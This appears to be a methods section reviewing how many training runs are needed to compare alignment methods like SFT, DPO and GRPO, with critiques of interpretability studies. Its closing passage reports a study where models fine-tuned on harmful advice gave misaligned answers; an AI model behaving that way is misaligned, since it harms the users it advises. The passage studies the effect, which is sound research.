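Occasional failures are just as easy to miss. One of the three runs that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained did much worse than the other two, and they might have missed it if they had trained only two. Four good runs are fairly weak evidence that a recipe is reliable, because a recipe that fails 53% of the time would still succeed in all four about one time in 20.

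### How many runs it takes to detect a gap

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real gap of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of runs per method is roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16/d²

where d is the gap divided by the standard deviation between runs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A t-test needs slightly more runs because it also has to estimate the standard deviation. The exact numbers are 6 runs per method for a gap of two standard deviations, 17 for a gap of one and 64 for a gap of half a standard deviation.

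Researchers seldom know d in advance, so they may estimate the standard deviation from a few pilot runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) shows that a low estimate can lead them to use too few runs. In one example, the true gap is 0.9 standard deviations, and a one-sided test needs 17 runs per method. But about one time in six, five pilot runs underestimate the standard deviation by 40% or more. With a 40% underestimate, the same calculation gives only seven runs per method, which would detect the gap only about half the time. The paper recommends at least 20 pilot runs, followed by more runs than the calculation gives.

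That many runs is practical for small models. Li's runs of DPO variants on a model with 1.5 billion parameters took 14 to 27 minutes each on one H100 GPU, so 20 runs would take about five to nine hours. For large models, researchers may only be able to do enough runs to detect large gaps.

### Lessons from games and simulated robots

Researchers who train agents to play games or control simulated robots learned earlier that a few runs can mislead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. A test that reshuffles the group labels among the ten runs can't give a two-sided p-value below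 about 0.008, so the 0.0016 depends on the t-test's assumptions.

To check whether an experiment has enough runs, Henderson and colleagues suggest artificially raising one set of scores, for instance by 25%, and seeing how often a test detects the improvement. If it rarely does, the experiment needs more runs. They don't recommend a fixed number.

Colas and colleagues also compared an algorithm with itself, using five seeds for each side, and got p = 0.031. One such comparison in 20 should come out below 0.05 by chance. They then repeated the comparison many times with random splits of 42 runs. With five runs on each side, a bootstrap test, which resamples the runs, gave a false positive about 10% of the time, and Welch's t-test did so slightly more than 5% of the time. They advise against using a bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

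The largest of these studies is by Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games. Most published results on this test came from three or five runs. They drew small sets from the 100 runs to see how much a published score might have changed with other seeds. For one pair of algorithms, the published ranking was probably wrong.

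The number of runs Agarwal and colleagues needed depended on how they summarized the scores. With the median score across games, detecting a 25% improvement took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. The average of the middle half of the scores needed fewer runs because it varied less between sets of runs. They recommend reporting intervals instead of labeling results significant or not significant, since a non-significant result from a few runs is poor evidence that two algorithms perform equally well.

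These numbers don't apply directly to alignment training. An Atari agent learns almost everything during the run, whereas fine-tuned models start from the same base and often stay close to it, so they may vary less. But the choice of summary matters for internals too, because researchers need fewer runs if they choose a measurement that varies little between seeds and still reflects the differences they care about.

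### Searching thousands of features

If two methods were identical, testing all 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at the 5% level would still flag about 1,600 of them by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0000015. To get a p-value that small by shuffling the method labels across runs, researchers would need at least 12 runs of each method.

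With few runs, differences due to chance can also look very large, because some features will happen to vary little among the runs. If researchers have four runs of each method and no feature really differs, about one of the 32,768 features will still show a gap between the methods of nearly eight times its estimated standard deviation.

A better test uses only the largest difference across features. Researchers find it with the real method labels, then reassign the labels among whole runs and find the largest difference again for each assignment. The p-value is the share of assignments in which the largest difference is at least as big as the real one. With four runs per method, the p-value can be as low as 0.029 however many features there are. But a real difference has to exceed the largest chance difference in nearly every other assignment, so this test will detect only very strong and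 consistent effects.

Identifying the feature that differs most is harder still. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for SAE features that distinguish GPT-2 small's wrong answers from its right ones on a task where the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Out of 24,576 features, 146 differed significantly over 300 prompts, even after a strict correction for multiple tests. The strongest feature, which responds to cryptographic keys, differed by 2.93 standard deviations. When they repeated the analysis with five seeds, including the original, this feature ranked first for only one of them.

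The seed in this experiment changed only the generated prompts, while the model and the SAE stayed the same. Retraining the model could change the ranking further. But the top ten features had nearly equal differences, from 2.66 to 2.93 standard deviations. The features that ranked first with the other seeds had been second, third and fifth on the original list, so the list of strong features was more stable than the choice of top feature.

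The 146 significant results also describe only one model. Comparing one DPO run with one GRPO run on 300 prompts could give equally small p-values, but these would show only that the two runs differ.

Choosing the strongest features can even favour less reproducible ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs trained with different seeds on each of ten models. In seven of the models, the 50 features ranked most important were less likely to reappear with another seed than the average feature in the dictionary. For Qwen, only 6% of the top 50 reappeared. The problem was worst in models whose activations vary mainly along a single direction.

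Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a few features from one set of runs and testing them on new runs, using the same SAE throughout. With a Bonferroni correction, four new runs of each method are enough to confirm one feature, five for up to six features, and six for up to 23. These are best cases, in which every run of one method scores higher on the feature than every run of the other.

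A feature can differ on average between two methods without appearing in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues treated the number of retrained SAEs that contain a feature as binomial, and the same calculation works for training runs. If a feature appears in all four runs of a method, the true rate could still be as low as 47%. To show that it appears in at least 95% of runs, researchers would need to do 59 runs and find it in all of them.

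## What a difference outside or inside the rerun spread shows

If all of a recipe's runs lie outside its rerun band, the recipe changes the measured structure in a way that new seeds would probably repeat, but the model may not compute anything differently. If the runs lie inside the band, training may still have changed them all in the same way.

### A changed structure can do the same computation

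In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then A B C again, and has to predict D. They used an automated search to find the circuit for this task in five Pythia models. For each model, they ran the search three times on words from each of four frequency bands, from rare to common, and three times on a mixture, which gave 75 circuits in total.

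The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but that alone doesn't show that they are two mechanisms. Connections found with words from one frequency band also worked for the others, and in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of words also gave different circuits. The tests can detect real differences, as they did in small models that Makou and colleagues had trained to follow two separate rules.

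Chen and colleagues registered a causal test of their SFT result for this reason. They made one list of layer-14 features with edges that appeared only in the SFT graph and another of those with edges that appeared only in the base graph, then removed any feature on both lists. With graphs of 10,000 edges, this left 213 SFT-specific features and 206 base-specific ones.

They then gave both models 4,816 new prompts. For each prompt, they replaced the activations of one set of features with values from another prompt and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random features that were active about as often.

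In the SFT model, disrupting the SFT-specific features had 12 times the effect of disrupting random ones by the mean, but only 3.5 times by the median, so a minority of prompts with very large effects must have raised the mean. Some of the advantage over random features may also come from how the graph is built, because it keeps the edges with the largest activations and the control didn't match features for strength.

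These features might have mattered just as much before training. To find out, Chen and colleagues compared the two models. If Δ(M, S) is the average effect of disrupting feature set S in model M, the comparison is

J = [Δ(SFT, SFT-specific) − Δ(SFT, base-specific)] − [Δ(base, SFT-specific) − Δ(base, base-specific)]

J is positive if the SFT-specific features matter more in the SFT model than in the base model, relative to the base-specific features. Under the registered plan, J could be interpreted only if each set of features had a larger effect in its own model than random features did.

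| Edges in graph | SFT-specific against random, SFT model | Base-specific against random, base model | J (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 times | 0.3 times | Failed the check |
| 5,000 | 22 times | 2.0 times | −0.027 (−0.033 to −0.022) |
| 10,000 | 12 times | 7.9 times | −0.016 (−0.022 to −0.011) |

J was negative at both sizes that passed the check, though we would expect it to be positive if SFT had made the model rely more on these features. The negative values are small compared with the effect of disrupting the SFT-specific features, which was 0.373 on the same scale at 10,000 edges. The intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. A second SFT run gave −0.022 at 10,000 edges and failed the check at the other two sizes.

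Chen and colleagues also examined the layer-22 feature that lost the most edges under SFT. Deleting the features that feed it made it 4.9% more active in the base model and 5.7% more active in the SFT model. If SFT had cut a working connection, the effect should have been weaker in the SFT model. They therefore claim only that SFT changed which features are active together, not that it changed the mechanism. To claim that two methods produce different mechanisms, researchers would need to do such interventions on several runs of each method and find larger differences between methods than between reruns of the same method.

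### A shared change can hide inside the band

A result inside the band is a non-detection, which can't rule out an effect. Let m be the distance from the base model to the average position of a recipe's runs, with σ² again the average squared length of the seed deviations. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the expected squared distance is m² + σ² from the base to a run and 2σ² between two runs, so the base-to-run value is smaller whenever m is less than σ. Training could therefore move every run in the same direction by nearly σ, and the runs would still typically be closer to the base than to one another. For example, if m is 2 and σ is 3, the base-to-run distance is about 3.6 and the run-to-run distance is about 4.2. Adding runs to the band won't reveal the shift, because neither expected distance depends on the number of runs.

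Averaging the runs can reveal it because the seed deviations partly cancel. The expected squared distance from the base to the average of k runs is m² + σ²/k, and the table gives its square root for σ = 3.

| Runs averaged | Distance from base if m = 2 | Distance from base if m = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Researchers can also estimate m² from the original distances by subtracting half the mean squared run-to-run distance from the mean squared base-to-run distance. In the example, this gives 13 − 9 = 4.

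Researchers can test whether m is above zero by using the direction of each run's change. If training only scattered the runs symmetrically around the base, each change would be as likely as its reverse. They can therefore calculate the length of the average change for every combination of reversals and see how often it is at least as long as the real one. With k runs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ᵏ, or 0.031 for six runs, whereas the rerun band needs 19 runs to reach 0.05. The test suits weights and activations but not edge graphs, in which two changes can't point in opposite directions. It will also detect any difference in how researchers measured the base, such as a different GPU or prompt format.

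Real training runs can hide a shared effect in this way. When two runs' changes are about equally long, the cosine between them is roughly m²/(m² + σ²), where m is the size of the shared change and σ is the size of the seed-specific change. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, the weight updates from different seeds had a cosine of 0.026, so m was only about 0.16σ. The shared weight change would have been well inside the rerun spread, even though the runs changed the model's predictions in nearly the same way. Each run's departure from the average prediction was about a tenth the size of the prediction and had no correlation with the brain activity (−0.003), so averaging over seeds removed only noise.

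*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar contrast for three models that match images with text, each fine-tuned on two tasks with three seeds. Weight updates had cosine similarities of 0.14 to 0.24 between seeds, so m was 0.4σ to 0.6σ. Changes in how strongly the models associated images with prompts had cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.97, so m was about 4σ to 6σ. The same training would be inside the band when measured by weight updates and far outside it when measured by changes in these associations.

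### GRPO learned its task without leaving its band

On 100 held-out function-calling problems, Chen and colleagues' base model scored 0.53 and their original GRPO run scored about 0.89, a gain of 0.36 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.50). The SFT run gained 0.11 (−0.03 to 0.24). Yet SFT moved the graph far outside its band, while GRPO stayed inside.

The main claim in an early draft by Chen and colleagues was that GRPO changes behaviour without changing internals, while SFT does the opposite. They withdrew it for several reasons. They had measured accuracy on function-calling prompts but displacement on ordinary text, so they might have missed internal changes that GRPO makes mainly on its own task. When they tried to measure displacement on function-calling prompts, the results were too noisy to detect even SFT's effect. The draft also described SFT's gain as a third of GRPO's, but SFT's gain may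 be zero.

The accuracy also comes from the original GRPO run, which isn't one of the five runs in the current band. It was, however, inside an earlier band built on mixed GPUs.

GRPO must have changed something inside the model, since the answers changed. Direct measurement confirms that activations changed, by an average of 25.5 per token for GRPO and 41.9 for SFT. GRPO's result inside the band means only that, on ordinary text, the graph showed no effect distinguishable from the variation between GRPO runs.

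The formula for m² doesn't settle whether training had a shared effect either. In the three GRPO runs with matching recipes and lengths, base-to-run and run-to-run distances were equal on average, which makes m equal to σ. But edges near the cutoff could produce this result without a shared effect, because an edge that is in the base graph by chance may be missing from two runs for unrelated reasons. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by comparing the average of the GRPO graphs with the average of graphs from several copies of the base model with slightly perturbed weights.

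### Showing that two methods are equivalent

To claim that two methods produce the same result, researchers need a test that can fail when the evidence is weak. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, adapt a standard procedure from drug trials, with training runs as the unit of analysis. Researchers first choose a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least δ in either direction. Researchers then test whether the difference is above −δ and whether it is below δ, and they can claim equivalence only if both tests are significant at the 5% level. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −δ and δ.

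The first example compares two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The score measures how well the model distinguishes familiar images from unfamiliar ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The methods differed by only 0.006, which is within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, so the test couldn't establish equivalence. In simulations with the same spread between runs, even two identical methods passed only about 3% of the time.

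For an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the methods really are identical, the number of runs per method is roughly

n ≈ 17/(δ/s)²

where s is the standard deviation between runs. This is nearly the same as the 16/d² needed to detect a difference of d standard deviations. In the example, a version of the formula for small samples gives 12 runs per method, but about 42 if the true difference is 0.006. Knopov and Shvai recommend at least five runs even when the formula gives fewer.

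Researchers have to choose the margin before seeing the results, because the conclusion can depend on it. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models that differed in how they route words to specialised parts of the network. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the training loss, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

A developer can base a margin for behaviour on a decision, for example by judging that a difference of one percentage point in harmful answers wouldn't affect which model to release. An internal distance has no such meaning by itself. Two runs can have very different weights and nearly the same effect on predictions, so a strict margin on weights might reject models that behave alike. A margin on CKA could accept models that behave differently, because CKA is insensitive to some important changes. Neither margin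 guarantees similar answers on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

Some studies base the margin on the measurement itself. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two kinds of probe across ten models, using a margin of 0.03 on a correlation. That was twice the tolerance the study used to judge whether the measurement was flat across the top three layers. A difference within such a margin is small for this measurement, but it could still be harmful.

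Researchers could also set δ to the standard deviation between reruns. They would then be claiming that changing the method shifts the average by less than a typical seed deviation. This margin is easy to understand, but it is wider for noisier recipes, and a new seed can sometimes change OOD behaviour a great deal. Researchers could instead measure both internal distance and OOD behaviour across many reruns and look for a distance below which behaviour hardly differs. That would support a margin only for the kinds of input they tested.

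If researchers cannot justify a margin, they can report the smallest one the data would support and let readers judge whether a difference that large would matter to them. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in a study of whether language models can report on their own computation. In Knopov and Shvai's image example, the smallest margin is 0.043, more than four times the one they wanted.

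Chen and colleagues registered an equivalence analysis for GRPO, with a margin fixed in advance. The analysis required four runs at 300 steps, but one run stopped early, so they reported the other three and made no claim of equivalence.

Agreement between seeds is also a useful reference for comparing methods, though it isn't an equivalence test. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared LoRA with another small adapter on 17 tasks and 18 models. When one seed of an adapter newly solved a problem, another seed of the same adapter also solved it 82% of the time for LoRA and 85% for the other adapter. The two methods agreed with each other about as closely. This result is about which problems the models solve, and they could still solve them in different ways.

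### Comparing methods whose runs fall into clusters

A method's average across runs can be far from the value in any single run. Suppose an internal measurement is close to 0 in one kind of solution and close to 10 in another. If 25% of method A's runs and 75% of method B's reach the second kind, the averages are about 2.5 and 7.5. It would be misleading to say that B raises the measurement by 5, because the difference comes from B reaching the second kind of solution more often. Equal averages can also hide a difference, for example if every run of A is near 5 and B's runs are split evenly between values near 0 and values near 10.

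It is more informative to report the share of each method's runs in each cluster, then compare the methods within a cluster. If runs of A and B in the same cluster are as close to each other as reruns of one method are, the choice of method probably affects which solution a run reaches but not the solution itself.

Comparing the share of runs in each cluster takes many runs because each run provides only one data point, the cluster it falls in. The table gives two-sided p-values from Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a split at least as uneven would occur if the method had no effect on which cluster a run falls in.

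| Runs per method | Runs of A in second cluster | Runs of B in second cluster | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 0.004 |

These p-values are valid only if researchers define the clusters without looking at the method labels. Otherwise they could draw the boundary where it best separates the methods. The barriers between runs provided a way to group the two kinds of BERT solution automatically. Brown and colleagues found that CKA also distinguished the groups in the later layers, using only ordinary sentence pairs. But they had already sorted the runs by their accuracy on unfamiliar sentences, and they didn't test whether CKA could find the groups without that sorting.

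A rare cluster can also make two methods look equivalent when they aren't. If method A never fails and method B fails in 10% of runs, five runs of B will include no failures 59% of the time. In that case, the average won't reflect the failures and the spread will look small, which makes it easier to conclude that the methods are equivalent. Knopov and Shvai warn that this can produce false claims of equivalence far more often than the nominal 5%. They recommend inspecting individual runs and estimating the failure rate separately.

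### Whether a large spread is itself the finding

When reruns differ greatly, some would say the lack of a clear difference between methods is less important than the finding that the method doesn't determine what a model is like inside. This finding follows naturally from the idea of underspecification. It also means that a safety argument based on the internals of one DPO run may not apply to the next.

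A significant difference between methods is compatible with this view. For a single number measured on equally many runs of two methods, both with standard deviation σ and with averages a distance g apart, the method accounts for this share of the total variance:

(g²/4)/(g²/4 + σ²)

When g is 2σ, six runs of each method are usually enough to detect the difference, but the method accounts for only half of the variance. When g is σ, it accounts for a fifth. Reporting this share alongside the p-value would show readers how much knowing the method helps them predict the internals of a new run.

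But a large spread needs as much checking as a large difference between methods. Some of the spread may come from the tool used to measure it. Makou and colleagues found different circuits when they repeated the search on a single model, so those differences could not have come from variation between training runs. The spread may also be real but have little effect on what the models do, as in the brain-encoding runs.

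The conclusion also depends on the measurement. Chen and colleagues' SFT runs shared about 70% of their changes to the graph, so on that measurement the recipe determined most of what changed. SFT's LoRA updates point in different directions across runs, but concluding from this that SFT doesn't determine a model's internals would be too broad.

There is most reason to treat the spread as the main finding when the internal differences affect behaviour. In Yang and Park's representation-copying experiment they did, since models improved on OOD questions after receiving another run's representation. Those differences came from pretraining. To test for the same effect in SFT or DPO, researchers could copy representations between reruns that share a base model and check whether OOD behaviour transfers with them.

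## Judging published comparisons that have one run per method

Most studies of what alignment methods do inside a model run each method once. Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, none of the recent studies of how reinforcement learning changes a model's internals compared the change with the variation between training runs. Studies with one run per method can still support some conclusions.

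A reader can use a simple calculation to judge whether a difference between single runs of two methods comes from the methods or only from the seeds. Let d be the difference on some measurement, and let σ be the standard deviation across runs of each method. If the methods were identical on average, two runs would differ by more than 2.8σ (1.96 × √2 × σ) only one time in 20. The difference is therefore convincing only if σ is below d/2.8, and the reader can consider whether so small a spread is plausible.

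### Six methods on three model families

Sinha and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with six methods each, using LoRA. They report one set of results for each of the 18 trained models and, as Chen and colleagues point out, don't compare the differences between methods with the spread across repeated runs.

Their main tool was a linear probe. At each layer, they subtracted the activations on a rejected answer from those on the preferred answer, and trained the probe to tell this difference from its reverse. They then used crosscoders to try to explain the probe results.

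| Method | Preferred and rejected answers became | Explanation from the crosscoders |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Easiest to separate | Shares many features with the starting model, which helps |
| GRPO | Easier to separate | Makes use of a few strongly active features |
| PPO, SimPO | About as separable as before | Leaves the features mostly as they were |
| DPO | Harder to separate in Llama and Qwen | Rotates shared features |
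| ORPO | Harder to separate in Llama and Qwen | Weakens shared features |

The explanations are less well supported than the probe results. KTO and ORPO shared the most features with the starting model, yet one had the best separation and the other was among the worst, so the amount of sharing doesn't predict separation by itself. Sinha and colleagues also suggest that DPO does harm because it treats preference pairs as a classification problem, whereas SimPO improves the model step by step as PPO does. But the SimPO model was trained on the same fixed preference pairs as the DPO model.

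The SAE evidence is weaker still, because it follows a single feature in each family. The SAEs were trained on only 200,000 tokens, and Gerasimov and colleagues still found unstable features after 10 billion. The stated dictionary size is 4,096, but the three features are numbered 6,910, 10,154 and 15,132, so some of these details must be wrong.

ORPO's internal changes may come from a training failure. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.33 to 2.12 on Llama and from 7.35 to 5.41 on Qwen, the two families in which the tracked feature became much less active. On SmolLM, both the feature and the score (4.84 to 4.70) hardly changed. An unsuitable learning rate could produce this pattern. If so, reruns with new seeds would reproduce the damage, and only runs with other settings would show whether ORPO itself was responsible.

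The methods also trained on different versions of the UltraFeedback preference dataset. KTO used single answers labeled good or bad, PPO and GRPO used several answers per prompt, and DPO and SimPO used ordinary pairs of answers. DPO against SimPO is therefore the cleanest comparison in the study and the best one to repeat.

### Whether agreement across families can replace reruns

Agreement across model families can probably make up for the lack of repeated runs, at least partly. Each family has its own base model and training runs, so a lucky seed is unlikely to favour the same method every time. If the six methods were equivalent, the same method would come first in all three families only one time in 36. Agreement across families also supports a broader claim than reruns on one model could.

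The argument is weaker for DPO and ORPO, which lowered separability in only two families. If six methods were equivalent and their ranks were random, the same two methods would rank lowest in at least two of three families 19% of the time. With only two methods, the same one would rank lower in all three families 25% of the time.

Chen and colleagues object that agreement on a direction "supplies no width; only same-recipe runs do". They were writing about agreement between research groups, but the objection applies equally to agreement between families. With one run of each method per family, researchers can't tell real differences between families from seed noise. Suppose KTO beats DPO by 5 points in one family and 4 in another, and loses by 1 in the third. The true gaps could be 5, 4 and −1, or they could be about 3 in every family, with seed noise producing the differences.

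One of the study's main conclusions is that a method's effect depends on the architecture. That conclusion needs reruns with different seeds more than any other, because a seed effect in one model family would look exactly like an effect of architecture. Even agreement across families can't separate a method's effect from the effect of anything that accompanies the method in every family, such as the form of data KTO uses.

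Agreement across families can therefore replace reruns for claims about the direction of an average effect, but not for claims about its size or about differences between families. The results of Sinha and colleagues do show that models with similar benchmark scores can differ on an internal probe, and they make KTO a good candidate for further study. Getting to five runs per method for DPO and SimPO on Llama would take four more runs of each, and those eight runs are fewer than half the number Sinha and colleagues have already trained.

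### SFT compared with reinforcement learning

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained SFT and GRPO models from the same base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They did this for Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and report no reruns. Using crosscoders, they found many features specific to the SFT model and few specific to the GRPO model in all three cases. They found the same pattern for the two Qwen models when they fitted one crosscoder to the base, SFT and GRPO models together.

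Shi and colleagues attribute the difference solely to the training method, but the recipes differed in other ways. The SFT model learned from full solutions written by a larger model, while the GRPO model received feedback only on whether its final answers were right. SFT's learning rate was also 50 times GRPO's. In the experiments of Nikolich and colleagues, raising the learning rate tenfold made the weight update about three times as long. If that pattern held, a fiftyfold increase would make it about six times as long. The crosscoders also used a kind of sparsity penalty that can make a feature look specific to one model when it is only stronger there.

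They also listed the 50 most model-specific features at five points during training. The SFT lists overlapped heavily from one point to the next and the GRPO lists hardly at all, which they interpret as continual reorganization under GRPO. But they trained a separate crosscoder at each point, and they note elsewhere that feature numbers from separately trained crosscoders don't correspond. Even if the features were matched, the GRPO lists would be unstable. So few GRPO features differ clearly from the base model that most of the top 50 would be nearly tied, and a little noise would reorder them.

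Their causal test has a similar weakness. They looked for features behind GRPO's better performance on other subjects, using questions that the GRPO model answered correctly and the base model didn't. Switching these features off made the GRPO model fail 14% to 46% of those questions, and amplifying them let the base model answer 13% to 56%. On questions chosen this way, any disturbance can only lower the GRPO model's score and raise the base model's. Random guessing among four answers would give the base model 25%. They don't report results for disturbing an equal number of random features.

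Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, reach a similar conclusion with attention heads. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions, then searched the base, SFT and reinforcement learning models separately for the heads that matter to the task. The search learns a weight for each head, with a penalty for using many heads. The base model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 heads.

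| | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 265 | 296 |
| Share of the base model's circuit kept | 52% | 68% |
| Share expected if the heads were random | 46% | 51% |

The last row follows from the circuit sizes, since a random 46% of all heads would include about 46% of the base circuit. The reinforcement learning model's larger circuit therefore accounts for about 5 of the 16 points between the methods. SFT's 52% overlap is about three standard deviations above chance, but it is small for a model that had one round of fine-tuning.

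To interpret these figures, we need to know how much two searches on the same model would agree. If two searches on the base model shared only 70% of their heads, then the reinforcement learning model would have kept nearly everything the search can detect. Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches on one model return different circuits. Rojas Nunez and colleagues report no repeated searches or training reruns.

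The 16-point gap would be convincing only if the standard deviation between runs, including noise from the search, were below about 6 points. The paper's figures suggest it may not be much smaller than that. In a separate analysis of training over two epochs, SFT kept 59% of the base circuit, 7 points more than in the main result, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The described procedure starts reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so the comparison is also not between SFT and reinforcement learning alone. If it did so here, about 48 heads that left the circuit during SFT must have returned afterwards. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can restore parts of a circuit, but a noisy search would produce the same result.

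Chen and colleagues found that SFT changes a model more than DPO does, and they treat this study, which compared SFT with a GRPO variant, as independent support for the direction of that finding. Together with the results of Shi and colleagues, this is fairly good evidence that SFT, as researchers usually run it, changes internals more. It is weaker evidence that the objective is the cause, because SFT had a much higher learning rate both here and in the study by Chen and colleagues, and that shared convention could explain the agreement.

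### Activation strength after reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) based their main comparison on four public pairs of models, none of which they trained themselves. Each pair was a model of about 7 billion parameters before and after a further stage of training. For every connection between two components, they used gradients to estimate how much the model's loss on its own answer would change without that connection. They defined activation intensity as the average absolute size of these estimates.

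They measured it on three sets of mathematics problems, using up to four different lengths of answer. The table counts how often it rose.

| Model pair | Further training | Measurements that rose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | 8 of 12 |
| Mistral | PPO | 12 of 12 |
| Distilled Qwen | GRPO | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 3 of 11 |

Intensity rose in 26 of 30 measurements after PPO or GRPO, but all 30 come from three trained models, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Measuring one model on more problems gives more information about that model, but doesn't show what another run would do. If further training were equally likely to raise or lower intensity, it would rise in all three models one time in eight.

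Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO differs from PPO and GRPO because it doesn't sample new answers during training. Only one of the four pairs used DPO, and that pair also had a different base model and different data. If one pair stood out for reasons unrelated to the method, there would be a one in four chance that it was the DPO pair. They also report that varying the sampling temperature in their own reinforcement learning runs had the effects they expected. This supports their explanation for reinforcement learning, but their conclusion about DPO still depends on one pair.

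The remaining result is a consistent description of three public models. A natural next step would be to continue SFT for as long as the reinforcement learning lasted, since any further training on mathematics might raise the intensity.

### Which weights training changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) includes a run with a second seed, so part of the study can be judged against a rerun. It reports that reinforcement learning and preference methods left 68.5% to 96% of the weights in public models unchanged, whereas SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also studied two of these models, the DeepSeek-Math and Mistral ones. If both papers find the same model unusual, the evidence still comes from a single training run.

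They then tested whether different runs change the same weights. The first two rows below compare DPO runs that start from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a public model. The third compares a DPO run with a public model trained by PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. Both start from a base other than Tulu-3-8B-SFT.

| What differs between the runs | Overlap | By chance | Ratio | Share of possible excess |
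|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 1.6 | 38% |
| Data | 67.1% | 36.7% | 1.8 | 48% |
| Seed, data and method | 59.1% | 23.0% | 2.6 | 47% |

Overlap is the share of one run's changed weights that the other run also changed. In the last two rows, the share is of the weights changed by the run that changed fewer. Using the other run's changed weights instead gives 26.7% against 14.6% by chance for different data, and 33.2% against 12.9% when everything differs. The ratios to chance stay the same. Because a ratio can rise higher when the chance level is low, the last column divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess.

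Mukherjee and colleagues emphasize that every overlap is well above chance, but the overlap between seeds in the first row is a more useful baseline. Two runs that differ only in seed already disagree on about 40% of the weights they change, and changing the data lowers the overlap no further relative to chance. If a method determined which weights change, we would expect a DPO run to overlap less with a PRIME run than with another DPO run. The third row shows no sign of that, but it uses a different base model and has no seed pair of its own, so the overlap between seeds might have been higher there. Each row also compares only one pair of runs.

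The chance level may be too low as well. Mukherjee and colleagues count a weight as changed if it moves by more than 0.00001, but the models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes, and a weight of 0.003 by only about 0.000008. Runs from the same base start with the same small weights, whose stored values change most easily, so the sets of changed weights could overlap more than random sets do even if training pushed the weights in unrelated ways. A fairer baseline would choose random weights whose sizes match those of the changed weights.

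The contrast between reinforcement learning and SFT also depends on the data. SFT on correct answers the model generated itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore name how close the training data is to the model's own output as a primary cause. A researcher comparing ordinary SFT with ordinary reinforcement learning would have attributed this effect to the method, and running more seeds would have made the mistake look more certain.

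### When the claim is that models are alike

Reruns are just as necessary for claims of similarity. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the base model's activations in a misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models.

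Chance can't explain this overlap, since three random lists of five heads would almost never share even one. The heads also affect behaviour. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the base model's, misaligned answers fell from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model and from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model. Replacing random heads from the same layers had little effect in those two models. In the medical model, the rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9% when the top five heads were replaced, and to 33.5% when random heads were replaced.

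All three runs used the same seed, 0. If that seed also set the initial adapter weights, the same directions were easiest to change in all three models at the start of training, which may have made the same heads more likely to recur. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that they haven't shown the heads recur with other seeds.

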